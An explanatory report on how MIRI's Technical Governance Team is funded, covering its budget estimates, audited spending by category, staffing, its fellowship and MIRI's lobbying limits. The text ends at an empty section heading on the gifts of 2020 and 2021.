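# The funding and budget of MIRI's Technical Governance Team

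## How MIRI came to fund a technical governance team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more intelligent than people. For most of its history it did alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Since 2023 it has mainly tried to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. MIRI's Technical Governance Team (TGT), which began in February 2024, researches how governments could halt, monitor or regulate that development. MIRI publishes no separate budget for the team, whose costs are part of the whole organisation's spending. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) expected that total to reach about $7.1 million for the year.

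### Why MIRI gave up on its main research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it first called "the Friendly AI problem". According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in reducing existential risk and in reasoning better from about 2006 to 2012, and from 2013 it worked on Agent Foundations, mathematical theory about what it means for something to reason and act. In 2017 it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment projects, most of which it kept private.

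In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The research aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of numerical weights that developers use to train today's systems. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself.

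MIRI gave up on its 2017 projects partly because they were moving too slowly. Soares argued that alignment researchers have to finish before someone builds an AI with general human-level abilities, so a project too slow to do that is worth dropping for one with a better chance. MIRI's research leaders didn't think most alignment proposals from elsewhere were much better. Some of the projects' staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

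In 2020, this argument about time led MIRI to look for faster alignment research. Three years later, having found none, MIRI's leaders concluded from the same premise that governments would have to extend the deadline if researchers could not meet it.

MIRI spent the two years in between on what Soares called "regrouping". It kept its Agent Foundations group going without trying to enlarge it, gave some support to the 2017 projects, talked with other people in the field and wrote up its bleak views. MIRI changed course in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, which made them more pessimistic about how long alignment researchers had. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium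 on new large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited web page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority and that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had become chief executive. Soares became president. MIRI also introduced two new senior hires, Lisa Thiergart as research manager and Gretta Duleba as head of communications. Soares wrote in the announcement that morale had been low in recent years, and that wider awareness of AI was opening up political possibilities that Bourgon was better placed to use.

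### The January 2024 strategy update and its dissenting footnote

Bourgon set out the new strategy, which has three objectives, in the *Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024. The policy objective is to make it more likely that the major governments reach an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless actors. The communications objective is to share MIRI's view of the situation with a broad audience. The research objective is to maintain a portfolio that includes alignment work and research that supports the other two objectives.

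Bourgon said that policy and communications would "likely" rank above research, with communications as "instrumental support" for the policy objective. MIRI also valued candour for its own sake, as a generally good default, but it funded public outreach because that might bring governments closer to an agreement. If governments lacked the will for a moratorium, the next best aim was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decided to. Bourgon said such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but MIRI preferred them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. MIRI's US charitable status, 501(c)(3), restricts how much lobbying it may do, so it works with groups that are freer to campaign.

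A footnote to the sentence that ranks research last records a disagreement inside MIRI. The "Lisa" whose comments it reports is almost certainly Thiergart, the new research manager, since she is the only Lisa whom Bourgon thanks for comments on the update. She thought a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but that research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term and should keep a substantial share of its effort. She wanted that research to shift toward technical work that supports regulation, such as safety standards and ways to regulate by measurement, and she wanted more empirical researchers.

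Thiergart also disagreed about the audience. She thought that the people to convince were government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at the AI companies, and that strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the general public. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing the AI companies and building a consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation.

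Some readers who commented on the update questioned its main premise. One thought that researchers might solve alignment within ten years. By this reader's rough count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, so the lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was too hard to solve. Another worried that if MIRI based its public case on the difficulty of alignment and the field then appeared to make progress, nobody would listen to its other warnings. A defender of the strategy replied that the premise was sound but agreed that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without it. That seems right, and it applies to the governance team too. The strongest reason to pay people to design a halt is the belief that alignment research will not be ready in time, although some of what they design would also be useful against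 other dangers, such as terrorists' use of AI.

### The founding of the team

According to MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart* profile page, Thiergart founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024, about a month after the update appeared. The team's aims were close to what she had asked for in the footnote. The sequence alone does not show that her objection led to the team's creation, and Bourgon had already allowed for research in support of policy. Still, before founding the team, Thiergart had argued publicly that such research deserved more weight than MIRI's leadership was giving it.

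MIRI first publicly announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) that it was launching a technical AI governance team and taking applications from researchers and technical writers. The team had two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who had joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment, and it hoped to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. Much of its planned work concerned existing or forthcoming rules. The team would look for weaknesses in Responsible Scaling Policies, AI companies' own promises to add safeguards as their models become more capable, and propose amendments or alternatives. It would also advise policymakers and answer requests for comment from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the European Union and the United Nations.

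Nothing on that list involved designing a worldwide halt, though Stewart wrote that the team would favour proposals that could keep working as AI approached and passed human ability. Advocating a halt was the job of the communications team, whose strategy MIRI (2024) published on 29 May. Duleba, who wrote it, gave the objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that MIRI would try to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development everywhere. The main audience was policymakers and their staff, then the advisers they trust, and then the general public, whose opinion elected politicians follow. Duleba ruled out grass-roots protest and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, saying that neither suited MIRI's strengths.

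In the January update, Bourgon had treated research as a single objective and put it last. The communications strategy separated the two kinds of research. Duleba wrote there that MIRI had come to prioritise "policy, communications, and technical governance research over technical alignment research", but did not say how it would divide its money or staff among the first three. Along with the call for a shutdown, MIRI was making a "less dramatic request", that governments and AI companies install the off switch. Duleba defined the switch as international controls on computing power, strong enough to stop any dangerous AI project, together with working procedures for using them. The communications team needed the technical governance team to work out what those controls would be.

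Within weeks, the new priorities led MIRI to part ways with its Agent Foundations team. MIRI (2024) announced the split in its June 2024 newsletter, after considering whether to redirect the team or host it as an independent project with its own restricted funding. One reader asked why MIRI, which wanted a pause, would stop supporting the research that a pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, but that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. The employee also thought it was good that such work existed. Others welcomed the split because the team could now seek money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

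After that, governance was the growing part of MIRI's research. A member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by a user named Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the research portfolio as the new governance team plus some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI's accounts also count most of the team's work as research rather than outreach.

The team's work has since shifted toward the halt. Its May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, focuses on how countries could build an off switch and later use it for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft of such an agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in AI training,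 tracks AI chips and bans some research. Because the parties would not trust one another, much of the team's work is about how each government could verify that the others comply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods for the research ban alone, from whistleblower rewards to automated code review.

### Where the figures come from

The only sources on what the team costs are documents that MIRI wrote for other purposes. The January 2024 update, the April newsletter and the communications strategy explain why the team exists but contain no budget. Most of the numbers are in two year-end posts, the December 2024 update and the December 2025 fundraising appeal. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) adds what donors then gave. MIRI's audited accounts can be used to check these figures, because they record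 what the organisation spent in a year, whereas the posts mostly give projections.

MIRI had planned to hold a fundraiser in 2024. Stewart raised the possibility in April, and in May Duleba wrote that MIRI would be raising funds later that year for the first time in five years. By December, however, MIRI found that it had reserves for just over two years, and it published a short status update instead (MIRI, 2024). MIRI still asked for donations in the update, partly to find out how many donors who had funded alignment research would also fund communications and policy. The update gives spending figures for MIRI as a whole but not for each team.

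In a footnote to its December 2025 appeal, for its first fundraiser since 2019, MIRI divided its projected 2026 spending into Operations, Outreach and Research. Communications falls under Outreach. Governance falls mostly under Research and partly under Outreach. Research also covers whatever alignment work MIRI still supports.

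## What the team costs and how that compares with communications

MIRI gives no figure for what the Technical Governance Team costs. The team's size and the salaries MIRI advertises suggest that the team's staff cost between $0.5 million and $1.4 million a year, excluding any share of MIRI's office and administrative costs. MIRI spends considerably more on communications. In 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, it spent $3.8 million on outreach and less than half that on all research.

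### The 2026 projection

The closest thing to a budget for the team is a footnote in the December 2025 appeal that breaks down MIRI's projected spending for 2026 (MIRI, 2025). The median projection was about $8 million, and MIRI thought it might spend more than $10 million if it hired many people and took on large projects.

Of the $8 million, $2.6 million was for Operations, with $1.3 million for staff and $1.2 million for the "cost of doing business". Outreach was to get $3.2 million, with $2 million for staff and $1.2 million for programs. Research was to get $2.3 million, with $2.1 million for staff and $0.2 million for programs. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. MIRI called the split roughly even, although Outreach's share was 40% and Research's was 28%.

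MIRI planned to spend slightly more on research staff than on outreach staff. The outreach budget was larger overall only because its programs cost six times as much as the research programs. This is to be expected, since writing reports requires little spending beyond salaries, while publicity campaigns also need advertising, events and outside contractors.

The $2.3 million for Research includes alignment work and leaves out the governance work under Outreach, so it is neither the governance team's budget nor a strict upper limit on what the team costs. The figure also leaves out the offices and administrative staff that the team uses, which MIRI pays for under Operations. If MIRI divided Operations between Research and Outreach in proportion to their size, Research would cost about $3.4 million and Outreach about $4.7 million.

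The projection also includes $0.6 million to $1 million for people MIRI had not yet hired. MIRI did not say which teams they would join, so the Research figure may cover a larger team than it had in December 2025. In June 2026 MIRI wrote that large new donations would make it much more confident about hiring, so its spending for the year could exceed the median. It did not publish a new breakdown.

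### An estimate from the team's size

The team's size and salaries give another estimate of its cost. The team has had about four to six members, and MIRI has advertised salaries of $120,000 to $200,000 for its researchers. MIRI also pays for benefits and payroll tax, which its *Financial Statements* for 2024 put at $294,278 for Research, or about 13% of the $2.3 million in research salaries. At that rate, four people at the bottom of the salary range would cost about $540,000 a year, and six at the top about $1.36 million. At the 2025 rate of 18%, the range would be about $570,000 to $1.42 million.

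The true figure is probably in the upper half of the range. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, ProPublica's page of MIRI's tax returns, lists the pay of some staff. MIRI paid Thiergart $219,947 in 2024, the year she founded the team, and Barnett $196,142 in 2023, when he was still an alignment researcher.

This estimate covers only the employment costs of the team's own members. It leaves out contractors, travel, conferences, the time Bourgon and Soares spend talking to policymakers, and the team's research fellows. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, MIRI pays each fellow $1,200 a week for eight weeks, or $9,600 in total, plus flights and housing for an opening week in Berkeley. Adding a proportional share of Operations, about 47 cents for every dollar, would raise the range to $0.8 million to $2 million.

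Even without Operations, the high end of the estimate is about $0.9 million below the projected $2.3 million for Research. The $2.1 million for research staff would pay for nine people at the highest advertised salary. Alignment researchers and planned hires presumably account for much of the difference, but MIRI has not published enough to show how much each contributes.

MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which the auditors signed in July 2026, allow a tighter check. MIRI spent $1.76 million on Research that year. It also used about $325,000 that donors had restricted to particular purposes, and the accounts name only two such purposes. One is AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, partly by surveying experts. The other is the Eisenstat Research Program, presumably the work of Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician formerly on MIRI's Agent Foundations team.

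If MIRI counted that $325,000 as research spending, about $1.43 million was left for the governance team and all of MIRI's other research. The team's direct cost in 2025 was therefore probably below $1.4 million, unless MIRI recorded much of the team's work as Outreach.

### How outreach overtook research

MIRI's audited accounts also use the headings Research and Outreach, and they show how quickly the balance between the two changed. The last row of the table is the 2026 projection from the fundraising appeal. The support column combines management, general costs and fundraising for the audited years, and shows Operations for 2026.

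| Year | Research | Outreach | Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (audited) | $5.10M | $0.95M | $1.03M | $7.08M |
| 2024 (audited) | $3.25M | $1.76M | $1.47M | $6.48M |
| 2025 (audited) | $1.76M | $3.80M | $2.09M | $7.66M |
| 2026 (projected) | $2.3M | $3.2M | $2.6M | about $8M |

In 2023 MIRI spent more than five times as much on research as on outreach, but in 2025 it spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research. The Research total fell by almost two thirds while the governance team started and grew, because MIRI was closing down alignment work faster than it was adding governance work. The Research total therefore can't be used to measure the team's growth.

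The team did not cost $3.25 million in 2024, its first year, although MIRI's tax return could easily give that impression. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes the entire $3.25 million research programme as work "in service of AI governance goals", and the only results it lists are three governance papers, two on evaluating AI systems and one on verifying international agreements.

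But MIRI was still paying alignment researchers for part of 2024. The same return lists about $820,000 in compensation for Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who are known for their work on Agent Foundations. MIRI's accounts also list a $119,058 grant to someone outside the organisation under Research.

Very little of MIRI's policy work counted as lobbying for tax purposes. MIRI reported spending $56,933 on lobbying in 2024, and would have owed tax only on lobbying spending above $475,435. Research reports and technical advice to officials mostly fall outside the legal definition of lobbying, so the governance team can do a lot of policy work without coming near the limit.

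In MIRI's 2025 accounts, Outreach cost $2.04 million more than Research. Staff account for only about $0.64 million of that difference. Most of the rest comes from contractors ($989,000 for Outreach and $233,000 for Research) and advertising ($350,000 for Outreach and nothing for Research).

Two people may explain much of the difference in staff costs. MIRI counts Yudkowsky and Soares as members of its communications team of about seven, and in 2024 it paid them $599,970 and $236,614 respectively. MIRI does not state how it divides their time between budget headings. For less senior staff, MIRI advertises higher pay in research than in communications, where a recent job offered $80,000 to $160,000. In that job advertisement, MIRI described its efforts as "largely split" between governance research and communications, but its spending in 2025 was far from even.

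Comparing the audited years with 2026 requires some caution, because MIRI may have sorted costs differently in the audit and the appeal. For the audit, MIRI's management divides salaries between headings using estimates of how employees spend their time. MIRI doesn't explain its method in the appeal. It said there that it planned to enlarge the communications team in 2026, yet it projected $2 million for outreach staff, less than the $2.15 million in the 2025 accounts. MIRI may have expected some of its better-paid people to spend less time on outreach once the book was out, but it is just as likely that it put some of the same people under different headings in the two documents.

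### The book's costs and income

Most of the growth in outreach came in the year *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. The book argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but MIRI told donors that it would not bring in net income because the costs of producing and promoting it had "far exceeded any income". Before publication, the authors had predicted that they would never "see a dime" unless the book did dramatically better than they expected.

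MIRI's accounts for 2025 include $377,593 from book sales and royalties, up from $6,272 the year before. Over the same period, its annual outreach spending on contractors, advertising and conferences rose by about $1.37 million. The accounts don't attribute these costs to the book, and some of the money surely went to other things. But if even a third of the increase was for the book, the book would have cost more than it earned before counting any staff time, so MIRI's statement to donors is easy to believe.

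The book also makes 2025 an unusual year for comparing the two teams. MIRI expected to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others use what it already had, which fits its lower projection for Outreach. Even so, the projected $3.2 million is more than three times what MIRI spent on outreach in 2023.

### Forecasts and actual spending

MIRI's recent spending forecasts have been too low. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year, but the audited total was $6.48 million, 16% more. It also forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025, though it was highly uncertain how many people it would manage to hire. By December 2025 it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, but the audited total was $7.66 million.

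Hiring can explain a wrong forecast for the following year, but it is unlikely to explain an error of more than half a million dollars in a forecast made when the year was almost over. MIRI may be leaving some costs out of its forecasts. For 2025, these could be the restricted money, about $325,000, and $143,000 in depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment and office improvements over several years. Without them, the total would be about $7.19 million, close to what MIRI told donors. MIRI has not explained the difference, so this is only a guess. Whatever the reason, audited costs for 2026 could exceed $8 million even if MIRI keeps to its plan.

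MIRI has changed what it spends money on much more than how much it spends. According to the tax returns that ProPublica collects, MIRI spent $3.66 million in 2018, $6.05 million in 2019 and $7.72 million in 2020, when its staff was largest. It spent $5.33 million in 2022, $6.88 million in 2023 and $6.51 million in 2024. These totals differ slightly from the audited ones. The 2024 totals differ because the tax return also counts $27,581 in investment fees.

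The audited total for 2025 was still just below the 2020 total, even before adjusting for inflation. MIRI has thus paid for governance and communications mostly by giving up alignment research, without becoming a bigger organisation.

### A request for costs by project

When MIRI posted its 2025 appeal on a forum for effective altruists, one reader asked for a list of its outputs and its budget over several years. The reader believed that MIRI was keeping most of its work private in case it helped others build dangerous AI. The reader wrote that this might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money, but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The reader suggested that MIRI could at least give the costs of its non-secret projects, and the hours worked and general type of project for the secret ones.

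A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI wants to be free to try many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. The employee said the reason was not secrecy, and MIRI does publish some lists of outputs and, in some years, some budget breakdowns. The employee thought that this approach suited donors who were content to fund a series of experiments, and that those who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give MIRI less. The employee's examples of what donations had recently produced were the governance team's work and the book.

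The reader was not satisfied. Other organisations that change projects often, such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, still have to answer questions about past results and costs if they want money from donors who care about effectiveness. The reader asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded or failed, how it had divided its budget among them, and whether future projects would have similar budgets. Another commenter argued that a request for $6 million to $10 million deserved close scrutiny because the money might otherwise go to the world's poorest people or to animals in factory farms.

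In a second reply, the employee called the book and the Agent Foundations team clear successes. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. MIRI doesn't usually have a fixed sum to divide among its projects. It has a core administration that needs steady funding, a pool of money it can use more or less freely, and allies who might pay for a particular project if it ran short. Its leaders ask whether something is worth doing and, if so, how to find the resources.

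This answers the question of how MIRI makes decisions, and it helps explain why the governance team has no separate budget. If MIRI funds work as opportunities come up, it may never have set the team a fixed annual sum. But the employee gave no costs for the team or for any other project. The argument for flexibility is also much stronger for future spending than for past spending. Publishing what the governance team cost last year would not reduce MIRI's freedom, and to prepare its accounts MIRI already estimates how its employees divide their time.

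Privacy might be a better reason, although the employee did not mention it. The team has only four to six people, so a figure for salaries alone would come close to revealing what each of them earns. MIRI could largely avoid this by publishing one total that included the team's contractors, travel and share of Operations.

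## Staffing plans and the work the money is meant to pay for

In 2024 and 2025 MIRI repeatedly announced that it wanted a larger governance team, but the team has stayed small, with four technical governance researchers listed on MIRI's *Team* page in May 2026. The communications team had about seven people in December 2025, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and about twelve by May 2026. Until late 2025 the governance team mostly studied whether and how a halt could work, but MIRI now wants it to prepare measures that politicians can use.

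### Hiring for the governance team

In spring 2024 MIRI began recruiting to expand the team from two people to its target of five to eight. MIRI's *Career Opportunities* page advertised posts for a researcher and a technical writer. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP, would soon join part-time as a technical writer to increase the team's output and make its research easier for its main audiences to follow. Aaron Scher joined as a researcher in July.

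David Abecassis, a former video game designer whom Thiergart had mentored in research on US-China competition, also became a researcher, though MIRI does not say when. Even if he joined in 2024, the members MIRI has named total five, one of them part-time, which is the bottom of the range MIRI had hoped for.

In December 2024 MIRI wrote that it was eager to add "a few more communications specialists and technical governance researchers" in 2025, but it did not say how many each team would get. It was still looking for governance researchers on 12 September 2025, when a job site posted a copy of its *Technical Governance Researcher* (2025) advertisement.

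The four researchers on the May 2026 staff page are Abecassis, Barnett, Scher and Naci Cankaya. The team's own web page lists the first three, and Thiergart as "Former Research Lead", but not Cankaya. Filan is on neither page. The team has therefore replaced some of the people it lost but has not grown much.

Counting the team by job title may leave out Robi Rahman, whom MIRI lists as a data scientist and who would bring the total to five. Rahman helped to announce the team's fellowship in December 2025, according to a repost under the names yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025).

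### Thiergart's departure and the search for a manager

MIRI's page about the team does not say when or why Thiergart left. According to Thiergart's profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she became a senior director at IST and then founded Security Level 5, a company that works on protecting AI developers from attacks by the most capable states. It is building mock data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. This work fits her view in 2024, when she expected influencing those companies to achieve more than regulation.

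MIRI has since advertised for someone to run the team. The advertisement, *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*, lists the duties roughly in order of need: managing projects, including deciding which ones to stop; managing people, which covers hiring rounds and fellowships; and reviewing papers before publication. Original research is a "bonus", so MIRI was mainly looking for an organiser to take work off the researchers.

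The search may not have been urgent at first. In another version of the advertisement, MIRI said it was "primarily hiring for researchers" but was also interested in a manager. Neither version is dated. In May 2026 nobody on the staff page had the title of governance manager or research lead, although one of the researchers may have been doing the job.

MIRI has been short of managers since at least May 2024, when it closed a project to build a new kind of training data and wrote that a lack of executive capacity held back many of its ambitions. It had offered more than $1 million in that project, partly in the hope of finding someone who could build an organisation without much supervision from MIRI's leaders.

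### The communications team's faster growth

According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the communications team also began with two people, Duleba and Rob Bensinger. Bensinger had done most of the communications work alone since 2014. Three more people joined between February and late April 2024. Near the end of the year, Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

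Neither Duleba nor Sabien is on the May 2026 staff page, so the communications team has apparently lost its earlier managers too. But it now has a head of outreach, Harlan Stewart, and a "core communications manager", Donald Gauvreau. Besides Soares and Yudkowsky, ten people on the page have titles in communications, writing, media or outreach, up from about five in December 2025.

MIRI had planned for this growth. In its 2025 appeal, it said it needed people to follow AI news and coordinate responses, measure which arguments worked, and manage relations with journalists and allied organisations. It did not know whether it could afford one or two new people or many more. In a communications hiring post from about the same time, MIRI hoped to hire two to eight people within three months. The apparent increase of five is in the middle of that range.

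In the second half of 2024, the governance team began asking communications writers to help finish its papers, and Howe reported good results. Communications staff therefore do some of the writing that MIRI had once wanted to hire governance writers to do, so comparing the two teams' headcounts slightly understates how much labour goes into governance.

### What the new posts pay

MIRI's advertisements for the governance posts survive mainly as copies on job sites. One site, Built In, listed them under an unrelated start-up called Miri, but the descriptions are clearly the institute's. The table shows the advertised pay.

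| Post | Team | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Governance | $120,000–200,000 a year |
| Manager | Governance | $120,000–230,000 a year |
| Washington policy adviser | Governance | $100,000–300,000 a year |
| Research fellow | Governance | $1,200 a week for eight weeks |
| Most junior and senior posts | Communications | $80,000–160,000 a year |

The salary range for communications had no firm upper limit. MIRI expected to pay a "stellar" candidate much more than $160,000, and invited national media figures who were worth $500,000 a year to get in touch.

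MIRI budgeted $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff across all its teams in 2026. Five communications employees at $120,000 each, the middle of the advertised range, would cost about $710,000 a year with 18% added for benefits and payroll tax. If they started at the end of March, they would cost about $530,000 in 2026, leaving roughly $0.1 million to $0.5 million for other new hires.

One governance manager, one more researcher and one Washington adviser would together cost between $0.4 million and $0.86 million a year. On its original budget, MIRI would probably have struggled to fill all three posts early in 2026 while also expanding communications. Large donations that winter eased the problem, so if the governance posts stay empty, a lack of suitable candidates is a more likely reason than a lack of money.

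### From broad questions to legislative steps

In describing the work it wanted new governance staff to do, MIRI said in its 2025 appeal that the team had so far concentrated on "high-level questions", such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used in frontier AI development and what an international halt would look like, and was only beginning to work on details.

MIRI also wanted to know which steps governments could take immediately, given different levels of political will. If lawmakers were willing to monitor AI chips, the team would set out the possible legislative steps and the advantages and drawbacks of each. It would also work out how engineers could soon make chips report their use in a way that owners could not tamper with, and which laws would require this. MIRI wanted to turn the earlier research into "shovel-ready packages" that it could hand to politicians.

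MIRI wanted to support or hire people with policy experience, writers who could make dense technical material accessible, and researchers who could work independently. It also wanted more spokespeople, because Bourgon, Soares and the team's own researchers had been doing most of the talking to policymakers and national security officials. These meetings left the researchers less time to work on the proposals.

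The older plans were closer to academic policy research. The example tasks in MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* advertisement include studying how other industries manage risk, testing AI models to expose weaknesses in current policies, and writing reports on the limits of companies' safety policies. They also include briefing policymakers, so the change was one of emphasis. The team had been answering government consultations since its first months. By May 2024 it had sent comments to a US agency on AI models whose weights anyone can download, to the White House budget office on how the government buys AI, and to the United Nations on an interim report about governing AI.

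MIRI has so far published little that fits the description of a legislative package. Its 2026 updates include one memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international coordination on AI, and another about an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Both could be useful to a politician's staff, but they are background briefings. The team may be sharing other work privately, since it warns in its advertisement for a manager that its dealings with policymakers are not public by default.

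MIRI has acted faster on its communications plans. Its appeal had described a need for someone to follow the news. In 2026 its writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, which matches that need.

### The evidence MIRI offers donors

MIRI's main example of the governance team's recent work was a draft treaty that the team wrote with Soares, Yudkowsky and others. The team published it on the book's website when the book came out, then developed it into the longer draft international agreement, with posts that expand on particular points. MIRI also pointed to the team's research agenda, the papers that follow from it and the team's mentoring of junior researchers.

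The rest of the evidence was about the team's contact with governments. In 2024 and 2025 the team took part in working groups on the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, where it tried to make the rules more relevant to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Scher accepted an invitation to speak about verification to the scientific advisory board of the UN secretary-general. Days before the appeal, Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

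Donors can check most of this work, and it is a respectable amount for about four researchers. It shows that the team is productive and can get its views heard. It is much weaker evidence that governments have acted on the team's advice, and MIRI did not name any law, rule or official position that had changed as a result. MIRI wrote that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive but that it "remains to be seen" how far they would lead to action.

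MIRI also reported that people in government and at think tanks found the team's writing useful, and that some called it "top-of-its-class work". It did not name them or their institutions, so donors cannot tell whether the praise came from senior officials or from friendly analysts. Officials often have good reasons not to endorse an advocacy group in public, but MIRI did name prominent supporters of the book, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke. Naming a few readers who value the governance papers would make a better case for the team than anonymous praise does.

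### The fellowship and the Washington post

In December 2025, Brewer and Barnett (2025) announced a small research fellowship with the governance team. Fellows would work 40 hours a week, mostly from home, for eight weeks between February and August 2026. They would choose a project in the first week, from the team's list or their own ideas, and spend the other seven weeks on it with guidance from the team.

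The suggested projects span engineering, law and diplomacy. One fellow might look for signals that someone is secretly training an AI model on monitored chips. Another might work out how to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so nobody could combine them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. A third might study the US president's legal powers to halt AI development, or examine which measures built trust between hostile countries in past arms control talks.

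The stipend of $9,600 per fellow works out to $30 an hour. Twelve fellows would together receive less than the lowest advertised salary for one researcher, although MIRI also pays for their opening week and the researchers have to supervise the work. Brewer and Barnett described finding full-time staff as one of the main goals. The fellowship gives a team that has had trouble growing a cheap way to see how candidates work before offering them a job.

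MIRI has closed applications and invited people to register interest in later rounds. It does not appear to have published the fellows' names or results, or announced any hires from the programme.

The Washington job is the clearest sign of the new priorities. MIRI wanted someone to brief government offices, build contacts among people who work on AI policy, comment on draft legislation and turn ideas from MIRI's research into draft laws. It was especially interested in people with a strong background in government or a record of getting policies changed. Candidates did not need much experience in AI safety, provided they knew the book's argument well enough to decide whether they wanted to "push hard" for the team. MIRI said the pay range was wide because candidates' experience might vary. The advertisement is undated, and nobody on the May 2026 staff page had a matching title.

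### How much MIRI may lobby

Drafting laws and promoting them to legislators brings the team closer to the lobbying limits that come with MIRI's 501(c)(3) status. By default, the IRS judges whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities by considering all the circumstances, including the time that staff and volunteers spend on it. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

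A charity can instead choose the expenditure test, a clearer rule that sets a limit in dollars. In its tax return for 2024, *Form 990* (2025), MIRI completed the part reserved for charities that have chosen this test.

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* page gives the formula. For a charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its charitable purposes, the limit is $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million. If all of MIRI's projected $8 million counts, the calculation is:

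$225,000 + 5% × ($8,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $550,000

On a budget of $10 million, the upper end of MIRI's projection, the lobbying limit would be $650,000. A quarter of the limit, or $137,500 on a budget of $8 million, can go to grassroots lobbying, which tries to influence legislation through public opinion. This lower limit matters more to the communications team.

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. According to the IRS, it loses its tax exemption if its lobbying spending over four years averages more than 150% of the limit.

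In 2024 MIRI spent about an eighth of what it could have spent on lobbying without paying any tax, although a member of its communications team wrote in a reply to Roko that its charitable status limited its work in Washington. It reported no grassroots lobbying that year. The return also shows $232,701 of lobbying in one earlier year, presumably 2023, so MIRI's reported lobbying seems to have fallen by about three quarters in the year it founded the governance team.

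The new legislative work could use more of the lobbying allowance. The IRS definition of specific legislation covers bills that lawmakers have introduced and specific proposals that a charity supports or opposes. Urging a senator's office to adopt MIRI's draft of a chip-monitoring law would probably count as lobbying, unlike publishing research papers. Even if MIRI paid a Washington adviser $300,000 and counted all of that person's time as lobbying, the total of about $354,000, including benefits and payroll tax, would fit within a limit of $550,000. A second adviser on the same terms would put MIRI over that limit.

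## Who pays for MIRI since the change of strategy

Most of the money MIRI has spent on its new strategy came from donors who gave in 2020 and 2021, before it gave up alignment research as its main work. From 2023 to 2025 it spent $21.2 million and received only $4.1 million in new gifts and grants. Between December 2025 and early 2026 it raised about $16.3 million, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MIRI has not reported any gift earmarked for the Technical Governance Team.

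### The gifts of 2020 and 2021

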